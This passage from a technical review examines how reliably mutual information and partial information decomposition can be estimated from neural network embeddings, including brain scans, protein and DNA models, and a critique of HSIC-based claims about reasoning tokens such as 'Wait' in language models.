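| MINDE-J | 4.06–6.50 | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

No estimator did best in every column. MINE had a smaller maximum error than MINDE-C when the digits shared a class, but its error at 5 nats of shared brightness was 2.30 nats, compared with 0.93 for MINDE-C.

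### Why class labels in trained features are an easy case

The errors in the first two columns are small largely because the trained network that produced the embeddings tends to group each class into its own cluster. A critic then only needs to detect whether two embeddings come from matching clusters. When the MI is 2.3 nats, the true PMI is ln 10 for every true pair, so it adds no variance to the estimate.

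The clusters also explain why KSG worked so well even though the two embeddings together have 32 dimensions. If the clusters are far apart, an example's nearest neighbours all belong to its own class. Within a class, the two images are independent, and KSG is accurate for independent variables in any number of dimensions. KSG then counts neighbours only within that class, which is a tenth of the data, so its estimate is about ψ(N) − ψ(N/10), or ln 10. This is the right answer, and KSG reaches it without measuring any detailed 32-dimensional structure.

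The "known" MI also depends on how well the embeddings separate the classes. If a classifier could identify the class from an embedding only 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other classes, its answers for the two images in a pair would share 1.77 nats instead of about 2.3. KSG, MINE and InfoNCE all came within 0.01 nats of the higher, nominal value, which suggests that the classes were almost perfectly separated.

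With raw pixels, the critic has to learn to recognize the classes itself, and its only feedback is whether a pair is true or re-paired. Foresti and colleagues report that critic-based estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 images but were nearly perfect on embeddings of the same dataset. They recommend compressing such data before estimating MI. Success in the embedding tests is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can measure a variable the network wasn't trained to separate, particularly one that varies continuously or only faintly affects the embedding.

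### Tests on language model embeddings

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, compared estimators on pairs of film reviews. They embedded the reviews with two language models, Llama-3 and BERT, and compressed the embeddings to 16 dimensions. The exact MI was unknown, so they computed reference values numerically.

Their own estimator, VCE, is based on copulas, which describe the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each one:

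1. Train one flow for X and another for Y, so that each becomes approximately Gaussian.
2. Replace every coordinate with its rank in the sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian dependence patterns to the ranks, and choose the number of patterns by testing on held-out data.
4. Average the logarithm of the fitted density over the sample. This average is the MI estimate.

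With a single pattern, VCE makes the same assumption about dependence as 𝒩-MIENF. Additional patterns let it represent dependence that isn't Gaussian, without the full flexibility of a neural critic. With 4,000 pairs of reviews, the average estimates in nats were:

| Estimator | Llama-3, reference 2.1 | BERT, reference 1.5 | Llama-3, reference 0.9 | BERT, reference 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCE | 2.01 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
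| MINE | 1.83 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| InfoNCE | 1.64 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| MRE (critic) | 1.72 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 𝒩-MIENF | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

VCE was closest to the reference MI on the Llama-3 embeddings, but MINE was closer than VCE on the BERT embeddings with a reference MI of 1.5 nats. 𝒩-MIENF returned about half the reference value throughout, and its standard deviation over eight runs was at most 0.05 nats.

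### An estimator that needs no retraining

*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) introduced an estimator that doesn't need training on each new dataset. The estimator is a transformer trained once on many synthetic distributions. It takes a sample from a new distribution as context and predicts the direction from noisy values back to the original data.

To estimate MI, ALICE predicts this direction for a noisy X twice, first with an equally noisy Y and then with the original Y. It does the same for Y, then averages the squared differences between the paired predictions, weighting them by noise level. The calculation resembles MINDE's, but ALICE keeps the network fixed. Its estimate therefore no longer depends on the random start of a new training run, though it still depends on which examples are in the context.

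Franzese and colleagues tested ALICE on the 40 tasks that Czyż and colleagues developed. With 1,000 examples, the larger of its two versions had an average error of 0.092 nats, compared with 0.353 for MINDE and 0.887 for InfoNCE. With 10,000, its error was 0.060 and MINDE's was 0.065, so the advantage was mostly on small samples. Canonical correlation analysis, a classical linear method, was the best alternative at 1,000 examples, with an error of 0.195. It probably did so well because many of the tasks start from Gaussian data.

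The widest task had 100 dimensions for X and Y combined, far fewer than two language model embeddings have. The pretrained model's size already mattered on the seven widest tasks, which had 50 or 100 dimensions. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the larger version's error on these tasks fell from 0.153 to 0.086 nats, but the smaller version's rose from 0.197 to 0.241. More data therefore won't necessarily correct an error that comes from the pretrained model.

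### Checks that need no known answer

The true MI of real embeddings is seldom known, but MI always satisfies certain properties. Song and Ermon proposed self-consistency tests based on two of them. Adding a processed copy of Y to Y must leave its MI with X unchanged, because the copy contains no new information. Combining two independent pairs that have the same MI must double it. Song and Ermon found that existing estimators violated basic properties of this kind.

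Foresti and colleagues' tests with 100,000 examples show how additivity fails. They combined more and more independent Gaussian pairs, each with an MI of 2 nats, so the estimate should double from each row to the next:

| Pairs | True MI (nats) | InfoNCE | NWJ | MINE | KSG | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.58 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
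| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 5.71 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.24 | 6.13 | 9.74 | 8.93 | 15.66 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 6.05 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 31.00 |
| 32 | 64 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 9.66 | 6.61 | 58.63 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 5.84 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 99.58 |

Every estimator nearly passes the test in the first two rows. InfoNCE then levels off at 6.24 nats (ln 512), its maximum for a batch of 512. KSG rises to 8.93 nats and then falls while the true MI keeps growing. MINDE-C comes closest, although its estimate grows only 1.7-fold in the last step.

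One-to-one maps of each variable leave mutual information unchanged, so they should not change an estimate either. For four pairs, mapping each Gaussian variable to a uniform one reduced MINE's estimate from 6.66 to 5.50 nats, KSG's from 7.38 to 6.77 and MINDE-C's from 7.81 to 7.25. InfoNCE passes this check for 64 pairs, returning 6.24 nats before and after the map, but that value is about 122 nats too low. An estimator can therefore pass a consistency test simply because it has stopped responding to the data.

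### When a ranking is right although the values are wrong

Many interpretability claims need only a ranking, such as which layer or token carries more information. An inaccurate estimator can still rank items correctly if its estimate increases with the true MI in the same way for every item. On the review embeddings, 𝒩-MIENF's estimates were between 43% and 55% of the reference values, but they ranked all four cases correctly.

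The comparison was also reliable in a search for signals in plant DNA. Franzese and colleagues used ALICE to estimate the MI between a window of four or six DNA letters and whether the sequence contained a promoter, the region that helps start a gene's activity. The estimate peaked 30 to 32 letters before the point where copying of the gene begins, within the range of 26 to 39 where biologists expect a known promoter signal. An earlier diffusion-based estimator located the same signal, although its background values were substantially higher. Within each scan, every window had the same length and came from the same set of sequences, so much of the bias was probably common to all of them.

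Rankings fail when the items differ in something that affects the estimator's bias, such as the shape of the distribution. Chen and colleagues also tested two sets of artificial images, rectangles and blurred spots, both compressed to 16 dimensions. 𝒩-MIENF ranked the spots above the rectangles, returning 2.42 nats for spots with a true MI of 3 nats and 1.54 for rectangles with a true MI of 7. MINDE-J was even less consistent, with average estimates ranging from 31 to 288 nats for four distributions that all had a true MI of 128.

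Width can reverse a ranking too. In the additivity test, KSG gave a lower estimate for 64 pairs with 128 nats than for 4 pairs with 8 nats, so it could rank a wide embedding below a narrow one that carries much less information. InfoNCE can't rank items that reach its ceiling.

Unequal sample sizes can distort comparisons even when the distribution is the same. In the first table of this section, MINDE-C averaged 28.90 nats with 1,000 examples and 8.12 with 10,000. A researcher who made separate estimates for rare and common tokens could conclude that the rare ones were far more informative, even if the only difference was the number of examples.

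Comparing layers of the same network avoids some of these problems because the layers often have the same width and always have the same number of inputs. But the shape of the embeddings can still change from layer to layer, which can change the bias. Repeating the comparison with an estimator from another family is a better check than retraining the same estimator, since the two families are likely to have different biases. But Rahimimovassagh and colleagues' planted-signal tests showed that even agreement between families doesn't prove that the values are right.

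## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Many attribution claims concern two sources at once, such as an image and a question given to a model. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to distinguish information that both sources carry, information that only one carries, and information that exists only in their combination.

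### Three equations and four unknowns

With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, PID divides the information that the sources jointly carry about the target into four parts:

- Redundant information, R, is available from either source alone.
- Unique information, U₁, is available from X₁ but not from X₂, and U₂ is the reverse.
- Synergistic information, S, is available only from both sources together.

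Three equations connect these parts to ordinary mutual information:

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y;X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y;X₂) = R + U₂

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives

S − R = I(Y;X₁,X₂) − I(Y;X₁) − I(Y;X₂)

The three MI values therefore determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. Adding 0.1 nats to both R and S and subtracting 0.1 nats from each unique part leaves all three MI values unchanged. Calculating the four parts requires a separate definition of one of them, which then determines the other three.

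Most definitions also require that no part is negative, which is enough to determine the split in simple cases. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and both sources are copies of it. Each source carries 0.693 nats about Y, and so does the pair, so S − R = −0.693. Redundancy can't exceed what a single source carries, so R must be 0.693 and S must be zero.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it, so all 0.693 nats of information they provide about Y are synergistic.

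Noise affects the two cases differently. In the second and fourth rows of this table, each source is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. All values are in nats.

| System | MI of each source | Joint MI | Redundant | Unique, each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied bit with errors | 0.368 | 0.514 | 0.222 to 0.368 | 0 to 0.146 | 0 to 0.146 |
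| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Exclusive-or with errors | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |

The errors remove 68% of the synergy in the exclusive-or, compared with 47% of the information in a single copy. An error in just one of the two coins reverses the exclusive-or, so the result is wrong 18% of the time.

The noisy copies show why PID needs a further definition. Together they carry 0.146 nats more than either one alone, because two copies that agree are unlikely to be wrong. We could call this extra information synergistic, since it takes both copies to get it, or unique, since each copy has its own independent errors. The three equations are consistent with either choice and with any split between the two.

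### The minimum-MI rule and BROJA

The minimum-MI rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' MI values:

R = min{ I(Y;X₁), I(Y;X₂) }

For the noisy copies, this gives a redundancy R of 0.368 nats and a synergy S of 0.146 nats. The rule is easy to compute, but it always gives the less informative source zero unique information, whatever that source's information is about.

Nils Bertschinger and four colleagues proposed another definition in 2014, and the name BROJA comes from the initials of their surnames. They assumed that unique and redundant information depend only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. BROJA works as follows:

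1. Hold fixed the joint distribution of X₁ and Y, and that of X₂ and Y.
2. Consider every joint distribution of all three variables that is consistent with both.
3. Find the one in which the two sources together carry the least information about Y. This minimum is the union information, R + U₁ + U₂.
4. Subtract the union information from the actual joint MI. The remainder is the synergy.

For the noisy copies, the minimum occurs when the two sources' errors coincide. The sources are then identical and together carry only 0.368 nats, so BROJA gives the same split as the minimum-MI rule. Under BROJA, X₁ has no unique information exactly when someone with only X₂ could imitate X₁ by adding noise.

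Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026) explain in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* that the minimum-MI and BROJA rules always agree for Gaussian variables when the target is a single number. They can disagree when the target has several parts. For example, suppose the target is a pair of independent fair coin flips, X₁ is a copy of the first flip, and X₂ is a copy of the second. Each source carries 0.693 nats about the target. The minimum-MI rule counts all of this information as redundant even though the sources are independent, while BROJA counts all of it as unique.

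The same thing happens with continuous data. In an example adapted from *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, the target consists of two independent Gaussian numbers with unit variance. X₁ records three times the first number and one times the second, and X₂ does the reverse. Each recording has independent noise of unit variance.

| Target | Rule | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergistic |
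|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | Minimum-MI | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two coins | BROJA | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two Gaussian numbers | Minimum-MI | 1.498 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Two Gaussian numbers | BROJA | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.095 |

The minimum-MI rule classifies 62% of the information in the Gaussian example as redundant, while BROJA classifies 67% as unique. The three MI values are the same in both cases and contain no estimation error, so the conclusion reverses only because the definition changes.

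BROJA's answer is easier to defend here. The first number and its two recordings are independent of the second number and its recordings, so decomposing the two systems separately and adding the results should give the same values as decomposing them together. This holds for BROJA but not for the minimum-MI rule.

### Why there is no standard definition

Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition (PID) and find no consensus on which is best (*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, 2026). Researchers have proposed many properties that a good definition should have, but no definition can have them all.

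The two-coin example has been central to the dispute. Williams and Beer's original measure also gave the independent coins 0.693 nats of redundancy, and critics objected that independent sources should share nothing. But mutual information does not change if we relabel the target's four outcomes A, B, C and D. The target is then a single variable with four values, and the labels don't show which part of it came from X₁.

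A third coin turns this into a contradiction. Let the third coin be the exclusive-or of the first two, let each coin be a source, and let the target be all three coins:

1. Any two coins determine the third, so the total information is 1.386 nats.
2. Any two coins are independent, and the target is equivalent to a copy of those two, so no two coins should have redundant information.
3. Each coin's 0.693 nats is also available from the other two coins together. This gives three separate redundant parts, which add up to 2.079 nats.
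4. The parts must add up to 1.386 nats, so at least one other part must be negative.

Within Williams and Beer's framework, no definition for three sources can satisfy all three of these conditions: independent sources share no information, relabelling has no effect, and no part is negative. According to Liardi and colleagues, some definitions allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation about the target.

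BROJA's redundancy avoids the conflict because it applies only to two sources. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, keeps BROJA's synergy but defines redundancy separately, as the most information a variable can carry if every source is at least as useful as that variable for every decision. This works for any number of sources, but the three equations above no longer have to hold. Kolchinsky also tested five other measures on a Gaussian version of the two-coin example, in which the redundancy should be zero. Four gave a positive value. The fifth gave zero for two sources but a positive value when a third was added, although adding a source should never increase redundancy.

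*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) defines redundancy as the MI between two artificial sources that keep the original sources' relationships with the target but are otherwise independent of each other. For the noisy copies, this gives 0.222 nats of redundancy, 0.146 nats unique to each source and no synergy. The 0.146 nats that BROJA classifies as synergy is unique information under this definition.

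### Noise in continuous copies

If both sources are exact copies of a continuous target, the redundancy is infinite. Adding measurement noise makes it finite but can also create synergy.

Let Y be Gaussian with unit variance, let both sources equal Y, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each source. The minimum-MI rule and BROJA agree here because the target is a single number:

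R = ½ ln(1 + 1/s²)

S = ½ ln[ (2 + s²)/(1 + s²) ]

| Standard deviation of noise | Redundant (nats) | Synergistic (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.203 |
| 0.1 | 2.308 | 0.344 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.347 |

As the noise gets smaller, the synergy approaches ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, rather than zero, because averaging two readings with independent noise always halves the noise variance. With 768 independent dimensions, two identical embeddings would appear to have 266 nats of synergy about a third identical copy. If the researcher instead adds the same noise to both sources, they stay identical and the synergy is zero.

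A common numerical fix has a similar effect. When a covariance matrix is nearly singular, meaning that some variables are almost exact combinations of others, researchers often add a small number λ to its diagonal. Lyu and colleagues prove that this keeps their estimates finite, but it produces the same covariance matrix as adding independent noise of variance λ to each variable. Under BROJA, when λ is added to the variances of the target and both copies, the synergy approaches 0.144 nats per dimension as λ shrinks.

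Nearly singular matrices can also cause numerical errors. In *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025) extended union information to several targets. They found a small amount of synergy-like information in a Gaussian system that only copied its own past, where there should have been none, and attributed it to a nearly singular covariance matrix.

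### How estimation error reaches each part

Errors in the MI estimates carry over into the parts, because each part is a difference between MI values or comes from an optimization over estimated distributions. Under the minimum-MI rule, synergy is the joint MI minus the larger of the two single-source values. Under BROJA, synergy is the joint MI minus the union information, and redundancy is the sum of the single-source values minus the union information. In both cases the joint MI matters most for synergy, and it is the hardest value to estimate because it involves both sources and the target at once.

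Suppose that two 768-dimensional embeddings contain only noise, that the target has 10 dimensions, that all three are independent Gaussian vectors, and that the researcher has 10,000 samples. All true values are zero. The first-order bias formula for Gaussian data, d_X d_Y/(2N), then gives:

1. For each embedding, the estimated MI is 0.384 nats, as in the earlier example with a single embedding.
2. For both embeddings together, it is 1,536 × 10/20,000 = 0.768 nats.
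3. The minimum-MI rule gives a redundancy of 0.384 nats.
4. The synergy is 0.768 − 0.384 = 0.384 nats.

The researcher would conclude that half the information is redundant and half is synergistic, although there is no information to split. The exact bias formula gives 0.40 nats of redundancy and 0.43 nats of synergy. BROJA gives a similar split because both embeddings appear to explain about the same share of the variance in every direction of the target.

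Bias also creates spurious unique information when the embeddings differ in width. With widths of 4,096 and 768 and 100,000 samples, the single-source estimates are about 0.205 and 0.038 nats, and the joint estimate is 0.243. The minimum-MI rule gives the wider embedding 0.166 nats of unique information, more than four times the spurious redundancy or synergy. A comparison between two modalities could therefore make the one with the wider embedding look more informative even if neither carried any information about the target.

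Binning shifts the bias towards synergy. With eight bins for each of the three variables, the two sources together form one variable with 64 possible values, so the first-order bias of the joint MI is 63 × 7/(2N), compared with 7 × 7/(2N) for each source's MI. With 10,000 samples, the minimum-MI rule gives about 0.020 nats of spurious synergy and at most 0.0025 nats of spurious redundancy.

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* confirms this pattern in simulations. For binned data, the bias in synergy grew roughly with the square of the number of bins per source, while the bias in redundancy grew at most linearly. For Gaussian data, both biases increased with the number of dimensions, but the bias in synergy increased faster. In some simulations, true redundancy was larger than true synergy, but estimates from small samples reversed the order.

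### Correcting the bias

For Gaussian data, there is an exact formula for the biases of the three MI values, but not for the bias of the union information. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* therefore assumes that the union information has the same percentage bias as the joint MI, and reduces the union information estimate by that percentage. In the paper's tests on systems with 10 dimensions per variable, the corrected estimates averaged over 100 random samples were close to the true values.

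*Sampling bias corrections* found that the assumption often fails, because the union information has much less bias than the joint MI. Suppose the true joint MI is 1 nat with a bias of 0.8 nats, and the true union information is 0.9 nats with a bias of 0.4 nats. The estimates are then 1.8 and 1.3 nats. Bias makes up 44% of the joint estimate, so the method also reduces the union estimate by 44%, to 0.72 nats. The corrected synergy is 0.28 nats instead of 0.10, and the redundancy is also 0.18 nats too high. In the simulations, the remaining error could reach 30–40% of the true joint MI.

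That paper proposes two ways to estimate the bias in the union information directly:

- **Shuffling:** Use a shuffled baseline, which here is the average union information over many random re-pairings of the sources with the target.
- **Resampling:** Treat the estimated covariance matrix as if it were the true one, draw new samples of the same size from it, and measure how much the estimates rise on average.

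For Gaussian data, the errors left by these two methods tended to have opposite signs, so the paper recommends averaging the two bias estimates. In one set of simulations, this reduced errors of several bits to about 0.1 bits, or 0.07 nats. As a rule of thumb, the corrections work well when the number of samples is more than four times the combined width of the sources and the target. The example with two 768-dimensional embeddings has a combined width of 1,546, so it needs more than 6,184 samples, and it meets this condition. Having enough samples for a correction therefore doesn't mean the uncorrected values are accurate.

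### A test on brain images

Correcting BROJA at high dimensions requires many repeated calculations, and until recently each one needed a slow numerical search. Sheelo and colleagues derived an exact formula for Gaussian data. It finds directions in the target along which the two sources can be compared separately. If λᵢ is the variance that X₂ leaves unexplained in direction i, divided by the variance that X₁ leaves unexplained, then

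U₁ = ½ Σ max(0, ln λᵢ)

U₂ = ½ Σ max(0, −ln λᵢ)

In the earlier Gaussian example, knowing X₁ leaves a variance of 0.1 in the first number, and knowing X₂ leaves 0.5. The ratio is 5, so X₁ has ½ ln 5 = 0.805 nats of unique information about that number, as in the table.

Sheelo and colleagues applied the formula to brain scans of eight people, who each looked at 8,779 to 9,841 photographs. The sources were the responses of the primary visual cortex in the left and right hemispheres, with 1,011 to 1,633 measured points each. The target was a later visual area, hV4, in one hemisphere, with 334 to 758 points. Together, the sources and target had 2,813 to 3,704 points. The full analysis needed 656 decompositions and took 14.5 minutes, while an existing method would have taken about three weeks.

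With the left hV4 as the target, the average uncorrected joint MI was 167.9 nats. In a control, shuffling the target responses so that they no longer matched the photographs made the true MI zero, but the estimate was still 88.2 nats, more than half the value for the real data. All four parts were positive in the shuffled data, and synergy was the largest on average. The exact Gaussian formula, applied to each person's widths and number of photographs, predicts an average bias of 88.1 nats, so the known bias explains almost all of the spurious information.

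Correction reduced the joint MI in the real data to 79.8 nats and synergy from 50.9 to 16.4 nats, so synergy's share of the total fell from 30% to 21%. Results for the right hV4 were similar. In the shuffled data, an average error of 0.62 to 0.73 nats remained in each part. Correcting the union information by shuffling alone reduced this error to at most 0.08 nats.

This control favours the shuffling method because it applies the correction to data in which the true information is zero, as the method assumes, so it is weaker evidence that the corrected values for the real data are accurate. By the rule of thumb, even the person with the smallest combined width would have needed more than 11,252 photographs. Sheelo and colleagues say that drawing conclusions about the brain would require testing the correction at these widths and sample sizes, and checking how far the data depart from a Gaussian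 distribution.

### Data that are not Gaussian

Most PID definitions apply directly only to discrete variables, as *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous* (2024) points out. For continuous embeddings, researchers have to bin the data, assume a particular distribution, or use one of the few methods for more general continuous data.

*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) computes BROJA with copulas, the same description of dependence that VCE uses. It proves that stretching or bending any single variable one-to-one leaves all four parts unchanged, so they depend only on the copula. The method minimizes unique information over a parameterized family of possible dependences between the two sources. The true minimum may lie outside that family, so the result is an upper bound on unique information. If the MI values are correct, the method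 therefore never overestimates redundancy or synergy. Kolchinsky describes it as a method for low-dimensional variables.

Another approach transforms the data so that Gaussian formulas apply. According to Sheelo and colleagues, Wenyuan Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 using normalizing flows to make the relationship between each source and the target approximately Gaussian, then applying a Gaussian version of BROJA to the transformed data. Zhao and colleagues also proved that when both relationships are exactly Gaussian, the arrangement with the least joint MI can be Gaussian too, which makes the union information exact.

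But the joint MI can still be wrong, because it also depends on how all three variables vary together. In the simplest example, the exclusive-or, every pair of variables is independent, so all the covariances are zero. A Gaussian formula then returns zero for every part and misses all 0.693 nats of synergy.

Making each source's relationship with the target Gaussian doesn't solve this problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent zero-mean Gaussian variables. Let Y be another, with a magnitude independent of X₁ and X₂ and a sign that is positive if X₁ and X₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. Each source alone is independent of Y, so both relationships are already Gaussian and a flow has nothing to correct. Together the sources determine the sign of Y, which gives 0.693 nats of synergy. But the covariances are again zero, so a method that computes the joint MI from them would report no synergy.

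The Gaussian assumption sometimes works well on simulated neural data. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* drew nerve-cell spike counts from a Poisson distribution, which describes random events at a steady average rate, and estimated the covariance matrix from a million samples. The Gaussian values closely matched an exact calculation for a range of settings.

The assumption worked less well on recordings from animals that responded to a few separate stimuli. *Sampling bias corrections* reports that a Gaussian PID found extremely little information in two of three such datasets, so it used binned data instead. It also warns that a Gaussian PID can find redundancy or synergy that clearly isn't there in such discrete data. The same risk applies to an embedding whose target is a class label or a choice between a few answers.

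## Claims about reasoning tokens and protein models

The claims about reasoning tokens and protein mutations show how these problems affect conclusions about real networks.

### The claim about "Wait" and "So"

Qian and colleagues claim that words such as "Wait" and "So" are crucial to reasoning. They base this on sudden peaks in the kernel measure HSIC between the embedding of each generated token and that of the correct answer. The same models had weaker peaks before reasoning training. Both embeddings come from the model's last layer, and the researchers obtained the answer's embedding by feeding the answer into the same model. They call a token a peak if its HSIC score exceeds Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the scores in the response.

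They applied this to 100 problems. The average response was 490 to 512 tokens long, depending on the model, which suggests a limit of 512. Many responses probably stopped before the model reached an answer.

The peak rule finds outliers in almost any sequence. If the scores were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, 0.35% of them would be peaks, or about 2 in 512 tokens. An exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, would give 4.8%, or about 25. Qian and colleagues found between 2.6 peaks per response (0.5%) and 24.5 (4.8%). Random scores could produce similar counts, so the number of peaks is not evidence that some steps are special.

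The words at the peaks are better evidence, because random outliers would not favour particular words. But the study ranks words by how often they occur at peaks without adjusting for their overall frequency, so common words tend to rank higher. "The" is among the frequent peak tokens in several models, and the most frequent in QwQ-32B include "To", "the" and "we".

### What counts as a sample

HSIC compares similarities among n paired samples, but each score here comes from one token vector and one answer vector. With n = 1, the formula divides by zero. MI has a similar problem because it describes how two quantities vary together, and a single pair of vectors has no variation. The appendix to the 2025 preprint gives the HSIC formula without identifying the samples.

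They are unlikely to be the problems, because the study plots a separate curve for each problem. They can't be the tokens in a response either, because every token is compared with the same answer vector, and the HSIC between any variable and a constant is zero.

The samples are most likely the coordinates of the vectors, with the first coordinate of the token's vector paired with the first of the answer's, and so on. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) follows the same implementation and describes using a "512-dimensional subsample" of each vector. This supports the interpretation, though it doesn't prove it, because HSIC needs a similarity for every pair of samples, and using fewer coordinates would save a lot of computation if each one is a sample.

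If the coordinates are the samples, the score compares two particular vectors, and it is high when coordinates with similar values in one also have similar values in the other. MI would instead measure how well the token's embedding predicts the answer across problems. Rotating an embedding would change the score but not MI.

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Qian and colleagues specify that the "answer" includes the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final result. The embedding of "So" could therefore resemble the answer's embedding because both come from mathematical prose, even if the model hasn't yet computed the result.

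The published formula can't account for all the reported scores. With a Gaussian kernel, each similarity lies between 0 and 1. After the row and column averages are subtracted, the diagonal of each similarity matrix adds up to at most n − 1. The numerator of HSIC is then at most (n − 1)², so HSIC can't exceed 1. But the average scores are above 1 for six of the ten models:

| Model | Average score before reasoning training | Average score after |
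|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.313 | 3.351 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.197 | 3.302 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.767 | 4.035 |

Some variants of HSIC rescale the matrices and can exceed 1, so the software may have used one of them.

Qian and colleagues interpret the higher scores after training as a sign that reasoning models encode more information about correct reasoning. But the differences between model families are much larger than those from training. Every Llama model scores below 0.13 and every Qwen model above 1.3. After reasoning training, Qwen2.5-32B scores 67 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This gap more likely comes from the scale of the activations relative to the kernel's bandwidth than from information about the answers. The preprint reports a search over bandwidths from 50 to 400 but doesn't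 explain how the final value was chosen. Training could also change the scale of the activations and so raise the scores within each family.

Peak height, measured in units of Q₃ − Q₁, doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. After reasoning training, it rose from 3.36 to 4.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.55 to 2.60 for Qwen2.5-32B.

### The link to accuracy

Qian and colleagues also offer two theorems to connect MI with accuracy. They concern the total information that all the embeddings h₁, …, h_T carry about the answer y, rather than the score of any one token. The first is a form of Fano's inequality and sets a minimum error rate. The second sets a maximum, with entropy and MI in bits:

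error rate ≤ ½ [H(y) − I(y; h₁, …, h_T)]

The proof of the second theorem assumes that the prediction is the best possible guess from the embeddings, but a language model's own answer may not be. If a model encoded the correct answer perfectly but always gave a different one, the right-hand side would be zero and the error rate would be 100%.

A peak also doesn't necessarily increase the total information, because each embedding adds only what earlier embeddings didn't supply. If every question produces a different first embedding, that embedding identifies the question, which determines the correct answer. The total information about the answer is then at its maximum before the model generates "Wait" or "So".

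The suppression experiment, which used three mathematics benchmarks, is stronger evidence. Banning the peak tokens reduced accuracy much more than banning random ones, and that result holds regardless of what HSIC measured.

However, the random tokens are a weak control. The models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, most of which seldom appear in a mathematics solution, so banning a few at random would hardly change the output. The study does not report matching the two groups by frequency. Banning low-scoring tokens that are equally common would test whether the scores identify important tokens or merely common ones.

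Accuracy also sometimes recovered as the number of banned tokens grew. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model prevented from writing "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. They take these fluctuations as further support for the words' importance. The substitution suggests that the phrase's function matters more than the particular token.

Two methods for improving accuracy also test the words rather than the scores, so their results don't depend on whether the peaks are peaks in MI. The first passes an embedding through the same layer twice whenever the model generates a word from the list. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME24, a 30-problem competition, by a relative 20%, which would take a model from 10 solved problems to 12. The second method appends a word such as "So" or "Hmm" to a finished response and lets the model continue. On AIME24, it overtook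 the ordinary model only after more than 6,144 tokens.

### A different bandwidth, different peaks

Yauw and colleagues looked for the same peaks in three reasoning models, using 200 problems in each of four subjects. They set the bandwidth to 50 for the two Qwen models. For Llama-8B, they used the median distance between token embeddings, calculated separately for each problem. The percentages of problems with at least one peak were:

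| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

Taken literally, the logic results would mean that Llama-8B has moments of sudden insight in most problems and Qwen-7B has none. But Yauw and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't directly comparable between architectures, because the bandwidths differ. When they varied the bandwidth for Qwen-7B alone, the percentages changed just as much:

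| Bandwidth | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| 25 | 52.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 200 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 |

The figure for code at a bandwidth of 50 is 94.0% here but 79.5% in the first row of the previous table. The two sets of results should match, and the paper reports that they do, without explaining the difference.

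The bandwidth also affected which tokens were at the peaks. In logic problems, the most common peak tokens were punctuation at a bandwidth of 10 and words such as "So" and "The" at 100 and above. In mathematics, which the original claim was about, the three most common peak tokens were punctuation, spaces or digits at every bandwidth. But other models had reasoning words at their peaks in mathematics, including "So" and "Okay" in Qwen-14B.

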